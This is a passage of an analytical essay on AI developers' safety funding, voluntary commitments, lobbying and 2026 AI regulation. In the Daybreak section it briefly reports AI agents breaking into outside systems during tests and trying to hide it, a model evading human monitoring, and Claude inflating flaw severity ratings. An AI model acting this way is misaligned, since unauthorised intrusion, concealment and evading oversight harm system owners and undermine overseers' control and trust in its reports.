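| Anthropic's models reported a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms checked it | 6,376 |
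| Anthropic reported it to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |
| Anthropic's detailed ledger marked it "fixed" | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) used the last figure and called the result a staggering failure. The trade press repeated it, for example in Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). But Anthropic's broader count of 629 also includes flaws that maintainers patched without replying to its report. VulnCheck observed that the ledger gained only 15 fixes between early September and November. Over roughly the same period, the broader count rose by 208, from 421 to 629.

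Dividing 217 by all the findings gives a success rate of 0.6%, while dividing 629 by the flaws that Anthropic reported to maintainers gives 12%. The second figure better measures how maintainers responded, since they cannot fix a flaw they have not heard about. The first reflects how much faster Anthropic's models find possible flaws than people can check them.

Anthropic acknowledges this bottleneck. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported, and some had asked it to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. Meanwhile, paying customers had used Anthropic's security tool to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to customers repairing their own code, while open-source projects often rely on volunteers. Glasswing's budget does not reflect this reliance on volunteers well, because it offered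 25 times as much in credits as in donations.

The project has also given volunteers more work. In October Anthropic introduced a scanner that sends reports, without a human check, to open-source projects that agree to receive them (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers*). By VulnCheck's count, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws. They confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine.

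Anthropic's model, Claude, also tends to overstate how serious flaws are. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude classed 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%, according to Garrity (2026) in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. A volunteer who trusts Claude's rating may therefore put off more useful work.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and took this as a sign that the company had overstated the danger. That inference is weak, because the low number could also mean that maintainers repaired the flaws before attackers found them, which is the project's aim.

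Some of the repairs would have happened without Anthropic. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. Between September and November, the number of findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600, so other people were often finding the same flaws. Anthropic also expects many companies to have equally capable models soon. Much of Glasswing's benefit therefore comes from getting flaws repaired sooner, which gives attackers less time to use them.

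That time can be valuable, especially for software whose maintainers could not have paid for the search. The gain is less clear for a partner like Microsoft, which can afford its own security work. It may be clearer for Anthropic's two smaller programmes. One offers up to $15 million to help state, local, tribal and territorial governments close funding gaps, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. The other provides $35 million in credits for open-source developers and critical infrastructure, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026).

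Anthropic also created some of the danger that Glasswing reduces, by building Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws. Glasswing looks very protective compared with releasing Mythos to everyone at once, but less so compared with a world in which nobody had built such a model yet.

### Biosecurity programmes with few results so far

OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense programme offers free use of GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research, to groups working on defences against disease. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* invites proposals on subjects such as outbreak modelling, early detection and treatments. Published evidence of the programme's value comes mainly from the launch announcement, *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*, in which the partners described what they hoped to do. Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which helps DNA suppliers detect dangerous orders, looked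 forward to testing the model, and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University intended to use it to screen enzymes.

Screening DNA orders would protect people whatever OpenAI's motives, but nobody can yet compare the work with what these groups would have achieved using another model. Several already had substantial funding, including Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a large American government laboratory with its own supercomputers.

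The British AI Biosecurity Lab gives the companies less control. It will be an independent nonprofit with a scientific advisory committee, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), and will start by working to detect new diseases early and develop vaccines and treatments faster. Like the Health Effects Institute, it combines public and company support, but car makers give the institute cash, which the institute can spend on any suitable researcher.

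The government described the lab as having up to £300 million in backing, made up of £100 million of public money and £200 million of company credits, model access and support. If the companies' share costs them 40% of its stated value, as in the Glasswing example, they are giving up £80 million, which is less than taxpayers are. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) notes that at its launch the lab had no named director, site or start date, and that the government did not specify how long the £100 million would last.

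### Daybreak and the timing of generosity

Daybreak, at $1 billion, is by far the largest of the companies' programmes. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to organisations with small security budgets, including water and electricity suppliers, local governments, community banks and open-source maintainers. OpenAI wants defenders to use the full amount within six months, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion pledge has no deadline.

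The target may be hard to meet. About 2,000 organisations and workspaces were already using Daybreak when OpenAI made the commitment. If they split the whole sum equally, each would have to use $500,000 of support in six months, which is a lot for a small-town water company. OpenAI would therefore have to recruit many more organisations or give a few of them very large amounts.

It will also be hard to tell whether OpenAI has met its billion-dollar commitment. In one passage of the announcement, the billion covers access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another it is all subsidised access. OpenAI does not explain how it values any of these. If a utility pays $40,000 for access with a list price of $100,000, OpenAI could count either the $60,000 discount or the full $100,000 as its contribution.

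As evidence of results, OpenAI cites its earlier help for American water systems after a series of attacks. It offered up to $1 million in credits, access and technical assistance, and reports that teams used this to develop patches and confirm repairs without interrupting the water supply. Only OpenAI has reported this outcome, and it did not name the utilities or say how many repairs were made. Even so, much of this work might not have happened without OpenAI's help, because many small utilities have little money for security.

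The timing of Daybreak fits the prediction that donors who want a better reputation give more after a scandal. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test and tried to hide what it had done. OpenAI announced Daybreak on 3 September, the day it unveiled Astra, which it called its most capable model yet and which sometimes tries to evade human monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) also reports that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI therefore had unusually strong reasons to look responsible that week.

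There is also an innocent explanation. A more capable model makes attacks easier, so the day of its release is a sensible time to help defenders. A week earlier, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies had warned that time was running short to prepare for AI-driven attacks. OpenAI had launched Daybreak earlier in the year, and its $10 million in cyber credits dates from February, five months before the breach. The company may also have learned from the breach how dangerous its agents could be, and a sincere donor would then have given more too.

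Anthropic's record fits the scandal theory less well. It announced Glasswing in April and its programme for state and local governments in June. It did not disclose until 30 July that Claude models had broken into real systems during tests, according to its *Security* news page. The $35 million credit fund followed in August and a broader "Cyber Mission" in October, but Glasswing, its largest commitment, came first. Like Daybreak, though, Glasswing accompanied a powerful new model, and each vulnerability the model found was also publicity for it.

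The date of a donation's announcement is weak evidence of motive, because AI companies release models and report incidents so often that almost any donation will fall close to one or the other. OpenAI's motive will be easier to judge by whether it publishes how much of the $1 billion defenders used, even if the answer is disappointing, and whether it renews the support.

By that standard, Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing how few of its findings have led to patches. VulnCheck based its criticism largely on Anthropic's own ledger. At the end of November, Anthropic was still reporting 629 patches, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

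### Whether AI companies keep their promises

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments included testing models, sharing information about dangers and protecting *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) broke the commitments into 30 requirements and gave each company one point for every requirement that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024.

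The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple came last with 13%. The scores varied even more between requirements.

| Commitment or requirement | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 100% |
| Join a forum for sharing safety information | 100% |
| Share information with other companies | 56% |
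| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% |
| Share non-public information with government | 13% |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0% |

Companies scored best where compliance took little work or helped sell the product. Describing a model's abilities also advertises it, and all 16 companies earned the point for joining a forum because they belonged to the same government consortium. Eleven scored zero for protecting model weights, which takes expensive work that customers rarely see. This pattern is roughly what one would expect from firms that care about their reputation, although Wang and colleagues note that a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret.

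The scores measure disclosure, so a company that protects its models well but publishes nothing gets no credit. A company can also earn points for modest efforts. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. The requirements were vague enough that the two scorers initially disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions.

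Companies that signed the commitments in July 2023 scored 69% on average, and those that signed that September scored 45%. Climate Challenge, the American electricity companies' programme, showed a similar pattern. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first AI companies to sign were already doing more of what the commitments required. If so, their high scores are weak evidence that signing changed their behaviour.

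In an earlier case, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment in July 2023 to work on controlling AI systems more intelligent than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Fortune then reported, citing people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power and never supplied the promised share. Because the promise did not specify an amount for each year, outsiders could not have noticed the shortfall earlier.

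Competition may explain why a sincere promise fails. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) examines Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft using corporate documents, public statements and news reports. Frimpong distinguishes *ethics washing*, in which a company adopts principles mainly for show, from *ethics suppression*, in which a real safety or ethics team loses influence over decisions as pressure to release products grows. All four companies had visible structures for responsible AI, but Frimpong found that these often had little power to change strategic decisions.

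The study cannot establish that competition was the cause. Frimpong chose companies because they faced strong competition and had known disputes over ethics or governance, so the study had no company with less competition or fewer disputes for comparison. One researcher interpreted all the documents and interviewed nobody inside the companies. The evidence of conflict was noticeably thinner at Microsoft than at Google or OpenAI.

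The distinction is still useful for judging safety work, because hiring a respected team is easier to announce than letting it delay a product. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was slowing model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. It unveiled Astra within weeks. Astra may have been nearly finished when the slowdown began, or the slowdown may have affected later models, but outsiders can't tell how much the company gave up.

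## AI developers' giving and the course of regulation

The record of 2025 and 2026 in the United States and the European Union shows little sign that companies' safety funding delayed AI regulation. If it had, some officials would probably have cited the funding when they rejected or postponed a rule. Rules would also have stalled more often after large gifts than before them, and most often on the dangers that companies were paying to reduce. But AI companies and their executives also lobbied, paid for election campaigns and funded groups that take part in policy debates, which makes the effect of safety funding hard to isolate.

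### Which rules passed and which stalled

| Date | Decision | Effect on regulation |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | President Trump revoked an order that made developers report safety tests of their most powerful models | Weaker |
| February 2025 | The European Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI | Weaker |
| July 2025 | The US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws | States remained free to regulate |
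| September 2025 | California required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Stronger |
| October 2025 | California's governor vetoed limits on children's use of chatbots | Stalled |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposed delaying EU rules for high-risk uses of AI by up to 16 months | Weaker |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signed a safety law for large developers, with much lower fines than legislators had approved | Stronger, but less than planned |
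| December 2025 | Trump ordered federal lawyers to challenge state AI laws | Weaker |
| June 2026 | Trump ordered officials to test advanced models for hacking ability before release | Stronger |
| August 2026 | The EU gained the power to enforce its rules for general-purpose models | Stronger |
| September 2026 | California passed a new law on children and chatbots | Stronger |

The timing counts against the idea that safety grants caused the retreats from regulation. Most of the retreats came in 2025, but the companies announced nearly all of their $1.5 billion of support in 2026. The voluntary commitments companies made to the White House in 2023 are a more plausible cause because they came before the retreats. However, about three months after those commitments, President Biden issued the binding order that Trump later revoked.

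The federal government acted on cyber defence, the area that received companies' largest programmes, so rules did not stall most where companies gave most. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes the June order, under which developers give agencies up to 30 days of early access to new models. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. Anthropic had announced Project Glasswing, its largest contribution to safety, only two months before the withdrawal, and the project did not protect it from government action.

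One weakness of this comparison is that a model good at hacking gives its developer a reason to fund defences and also gives the government a reason to regulate. Giving and regulation could therefore rise together even if the giving made the rules weaker than they would otherwise have been.

Congress has moved more slowly than the states. In November 2025, Republicans were again looking for a way to block state rules (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). The following June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years and write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). A safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, 2026, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes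 three-year preemption of state laws*). By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

### The reasons officials gave

Officials who weakened or postponed rules mainly cited cost, competition and practicality. In his December order, Trump argued that 50 different sets of state rules would burden American companies competing with foreign rivals. The Commission saw no prospect of agreement on its liability law, and it wanted to delay the high-risk rules because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready. Governor Gavin Newsom of California said the chatbot bill he vetoed was so broad that it might stop minors from using the products at all. No official in these cases appears to have publicly cited the companies' safety grants or pledges as a reason to wait.

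In August 2025, OpenAI made the clearest attempt to substitute a voluntary promise for a law. It asked California Governor Gavin Newsom to treat developers as complying with the state's rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Newsom signed the state's safety law the next month without a general exemption of that kind.

The EU's code of practice rewards companies for signing. The Commission told them it would reduce their administrative burden, much as members of the American 33/50 programme received fewer inspections. But the EU code explains how to comply with an existing law, so a company that signs it still has legal duties.

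Officials' silence about grants is only weak evidence that the grants had no effect. A legislator who reads that OpenAI is protecting water companies may decide that a hearing on the subject can wait, and will never have to explain that decision. The public record also leaves out bills that legislators did not get around to introducing.

### Lobbying and election spending

AI companies have more direct ways to influence the law. Wilkins reports in *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* that OpenAI spent about $3 million on lobbying in 2025, up from $1.76 million in 2024. Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited amounts on campaigns if they do not coordinate with the candidates.

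The largest network, Leading the Future, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. It supports light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its biggest donors (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026). In February 2026 the network planned to spend $125 million that year (Bloomberg Law, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026).

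A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found in campaign finance records that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million.

The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge's slightly lower count puts the networks' spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million of the $50.7 million they spent on primaries.

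After that, the networks became more cautious. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. The most Leading the Future spent on such a race was $4.8 million, in support of a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". Democrats took control of Congress, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of their victories partly to anger about data centres. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

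Election money can influence legislators even when it doesn't win elections, because legislators may avoid angering a group that could spend millions against them. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) thinks that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress came from this fear, and that the industry's losses in November have reduced that power. The same may now be true of Leading the Future, which ended the campaign with just over $20 million.

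None of this power depended on safety funding. Andreessen and Horowitz can pay for attack advertisements without a reputation for supporting safety work. Comparing companies that lobby equally hard but give different amounts to safety work could show whether the grants make policymakers more receptive to lobbyists, but there are too few leading developers for a convincing comparison.

Events in 2026 also suggest that companies can gain only limited goodwill by funding safety work. AI developers announced their largest safety programmes that year, and in November voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. The programmes did not prevent a backlash, though the public might have been even angrier without them.

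### A donor that asks for regulation

Anthropic gave Public First Action, the network's nonprofit arm, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stipulated that the money was for public education and policy work, not for influencing elections. Such a restriction has limited force because money is fungible. If a group has $20 million from other donors and would have spent half of it on education, Anthropic's gift lets it move that $10 million to campaigns.

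The usual complaint about industry money is that it buys weaker or later rules, but Anthropic is asking for strict ones. In June, Anthropic (2026) published an *Advanced AI Framework*, written mainly for the US government. Its proposals for large developers include:

- testing models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and automated research that could make the other dangers worse
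- publishing a risk report at least every six months and allowing an independent evaluator to criticise it in public
- paying penalties that rise with global revenue and with repeated violations
- facing some legal means by which the government could block a model that might cause a catastrophe.

The framework also opposes overriding state laws unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's own proposals. Even then, complying with the federal rules would not protect a developer from lawsuits under state law. A company that only wanted to prevent regulation would have little reason to take these positions.

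Anthropic might still gain an advantage over its rivals. It already publishes detailed safety reports, so a law requiring them would cost it less than a competitor that publishes little. Similarly, the efficient firm in Denicolò's model profits from a rule because the rule hurts its rival more. Anthropic also wants tighter controls on exports of advanced chips, and limits on *distillation*, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Both would hold back Chinese competitors.

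On the other hand, the framework makes it hard for Anthropic to use regulation against small competitors. It covers only developers whose models take more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A start-up would be exempt, while OpenAI and Google would face the same duties as Anthropic.

A rule can benefit both the public and the company that asks for it, as limits on CFCs probably did in DuPont's case. The main risk from a donor like Anthropic is therefore that it influences which dangers the law covers and which remedies legislators consider, rather than that it delays regulation. The framework lists options for the agency's power to block models without choosing among them. Under one option, the agency could act only by going to court, and under another, it could not rely on its own assessment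 of the danger. Anthropic could still say it had supported a law if Congress chose the weakest combination.

Outsiders can learn more from how Anthropic behaves when a rule would cost it more than its competitors. No clear case has arisen so far. Forlini (2026) reports in *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* that, in the negotiations over California's 2026 chatbot law, Anthropic avoided coverage because it does not allow users under 18.

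### Money for critics and potential allies

Some gifts go to organisations that try to influence policy. OpenAI, for example, converted its business into a more conventional company in 2025. More than 60 organisations formed a coalition, Eyes on OpenAI, to argue that the original nonprofit's assets belonged to the public. Several of its members were then among the more than 200 community groups that received grants from the OpenAI Foundation, Vox reported.

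The state attorneys general approved OpenAI's conversion in October 2025, and its foundation announced the grants in December, so the awards cannot have bought that approval. But OpenAI had announced the fund in July, which gave groups hoping for a grant a reason to soften any criticism while officials were still deciding. However, the money came without conditions, and one recipient, PICO California, said it would stay in the coalition. So many grants went to community groups that some would probably have reached coalition members even if nobody had intended it.

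OpenAI also subpoenaed members of the coalition, including the San Francisco Foundation, for internal communications about their organising and funding. It issued the subpoenas as part of a lawsuit Elon Musk had brought against it, and was looking for links between him and the coalition. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that members saw the subpoenas as intimidation. OpenAI did not answer the Chronicle's questions. Its chair, Bret Taylor, has defended the OpenAI Foundation's ties to the company, arguing that the foundation will have more to give if the company succeeds.

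A second case began with the children's chatbot bill that Newsom vetoed. OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed the bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. Common Sense Media, the child advocacy group that had co-sponsored it, then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a competing one. Common Sense Media (2026) announced in January that it and OpenAI had combined their proposals as the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, told KQED that the partnership greatly appealed to the company.

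OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the measure, according to The Wall Street Journal, as cited in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding*. That is more than three times what the company spent on lobbying in 2025. The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition then asked child safety organisations to endorse proposals without telling them that OpenAI was behind the coalition. The San Francisco Standard revealed the connection, and at least two organisations withdrew. One organiser told the newspaper that it was "a very grimy feeling", as Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* also reported.

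In March, the privacy group EPIC (2026) and others asked OpenAI to withdraw the ballot measure. They objected that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue. At least seven families had sued the company over suicides or psychiatric emergencies.

The law Newsom signed on 10 September is named after a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. It allows companies to be held liable for failing to take reasonable precautions. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that the law also imposes time limits for minors and requires companies to alert parents to threats of self-harm. OpenAI supported the law and told Forlini that its role in the negotiations had been to explain to policymakers how the latest models work. It said that Google, Meta, Amazon and Anthropic had been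 equally involved.

If OpenAI's campaign was an attempt to pre-empt a law, it failed within a year, though it may have influenced the law's contents. O'Leary (2026), in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, presents the law as building on the company's work on the ballot measure. She welcomes its distinction between AI and social media, and says that legislators tried to preserve responsible uses of ChatGPT's memory feature. The $10 million funded a political campaign, so although the case shows why groups want to know who is paying, it provides little evidence about the effects of a research grant.

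A third case is the 14 policy grants that OpenAI announced in August 2026. More than 400 people and organisations applied. The recipients include the American Enterprise Institute, the Tax Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and they will report results in 2027. The grants total $1 million in cash, an average of about $71,000 each, which is too little for a large think tank to depend on.

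OpenAI says that technology companies should not make these choices alone and that it wants independent groups to challenge its ideas. The recipients may well do so, but OpenAI chose the subjects. Nine projects are about spreading economic opportunity and five are about resilience. One will define warning signs that an AI system is improving itself out of control, and another will compare ways of taxing an economy that uses more AI. None mainly aims to design a licence for developers or make them liable for harm. This agenda distortion is mild, since other funders can still pay for work on licensing and liability.

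### How funded testing can help regulators

Safety funding can also make regulation easier. A regulator cannot enforce a rule against manipulative AI, for example, without a reliable way to measure manipulation. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, put $500,000 towards tests for manipulation at FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, and $200,000 towards related work at Apart Research. Both groups were preparing evaluations for the EU's AI Office before it gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026.

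FAR.AI showed that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, though it refused direct requests for the same thing. Google then built its own tests for manipulation and cut Gemini's compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points. The research improved a product and also gave a regulator a method it could use on other companies.

Founders Pledge also gave $63,000 to a coalition that has developed a standard format for recording test results. The American government's testing centre has adopted the format. These grants are philanthropic, so they show that regulators rely on privately funded research, but not that industry-funded research would be as useful to them. A company has less reason than a charity to pay for a test that its own model might fail.

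Companies can reduce that problem by letting a public body choose the work. In February 2026 OpenAI committed $7.5 million to an international alignment research fund created by Britain's AI Security Institute. Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon also support the fund.

New laws have also required what developers were already doing voluntarily. Leading developers were already publishing safety plans when California made such plans compulsory in 2025. This supports the argument that voluntary measures make a law easier to write, because legislators could see that compliance was affordable. It also fits Lutz and colleagues' warning about weak standards, since each company still writes the plan it must follow.

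### What developers and taxpayers would pay

Anthropic's framework has two parts, which different groups would pay for. The first would make developers responsible for the safety of their own models, and the second calls mostly on governments to invest heavily in resilience.

| Proposal | Who would bear most of the cost |
|---|---|
| Testing models and reporting on risks | Developers |
| Protecting models from theft | Developers |
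| Independent evaluators | Developers, government or a pooled industry fund |
| Screening orders for DNA | DNA suppliers and equipment makers |
| Early detection of new diseases | Government |
| Stockpiles of masks and other protective equipment | Government |
| Repairing open-source software | Public funding |
| Security staff for small water companies, schools and hospitals | Public funding |
| Faster repairs at power and water companies | Those companies, with some public support |

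The framework says resilience requires governments, industry and civil society to work together, but it proposes no levy on AI developers to pay for it. Anthropic argues that many of the measures are worth taking however AI develops. This is a good reason for taxpayers to fund disease detection, which would protect people from natural epidemics as well as from weapons designed with AI.

The argument is weaker for some of the cyber measures. The framework proposes that governments fund agencies to handle 10 to 100 times as many reports of software flaws as they do now, because advanced models are finding flaws so quickly. Developers earn money from those models, while the public would pay for much of the extra work the models create. Voluntary programmes such as Glasswing cover some of the cost, but each company decides how much to give and when to stop.

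A compulsory contribution could be large without threatening the companies. If a developer spent $1 billion a year on research, which is one of the framework's thresholds, the 3–5% share that Matias and Epps proposed would be $30–50 million a year. Anthropic's two donations to Public First Action total $40 million. Britain's gambling levy is another model, in which the companies do not choose who receives the money.

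Who pays matters when judging a company's motives. A company that asks the government to pay for resilience may be sincere, but the request may also cost it little, since taxpayers cover most of the spending and the company benefits when its powerful models become less dangerous to release. Support for a levy would be stronger evidence of sincerity because the company would bear more of the cost.

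### Whether giving changes the law

There is good evidence that companies use charity to seek political influence. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) found that the charitable foundations of large American companies gave more to charities in a congressional district when the district's representative joined a committee that mattered to the company. A charity's needs do not change when a politician changes committees, so the extra money probably had a political purpose.

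Bertrand and colleagues also found that nonprofits with a member of Congress on their board were four times as likely as similar nonprofits to receive grants. They estimated that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, an amount about 2.5 times what companies' political action committees contribute each year.

This research shows why some companies give, but not that legislators did anything in return. The later *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) came closer by examining public comments on proposed federal rules between 2003 and 2015. Soon after a company gave to a nonprofit, the nonprofit became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments resembled the company's more closely than other nonprofits' comments did. The regulator's discussion of the final rule was also closer to the company's comments when nonprofits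 the company had funded commented too.

Even this evidence does not prove that the gifts changed the rules. Companies may give to nonprofits that already agree with them, and both may comment most on rules where the regulator is open to their arguments. The study also covered ordinary corporate philanthropy in the years before ChatGPT. Its findings give more reason to worry about grants to policy groups than about grants to repair software, because software engineers rarely comment on proposed regulations.

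Research on AI companies is less advanced. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, counted words in 424 articles on OpenAI's website. In 2024 the articles used "safe" and related words 687 times and "ethics" and related words seven times, which shows that the company prefers to talk about safety rather than ethics. The safety words were up from 64 uses in 2022, but that rise may partly reflect how much more the company published. The counts cannot show whether the language affected any legislator.

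No published study appears to isolate the effect of AI developers' safety funding on legislation. The timing of the gifts is public, and in some cases the developers' political interest is plain, but nobody has compared similar bills or legislators with and without the gifts. Researchers could adapt the method in *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* to test whether grants follow legislators who join committees responsible for AI, and then whether those legislators become less likely to support strict bills. One obstacle is that credits make up most of what AI developers have promised, and companies need not publish who receives them, whereas American charities must list their larger grants in tax returns.
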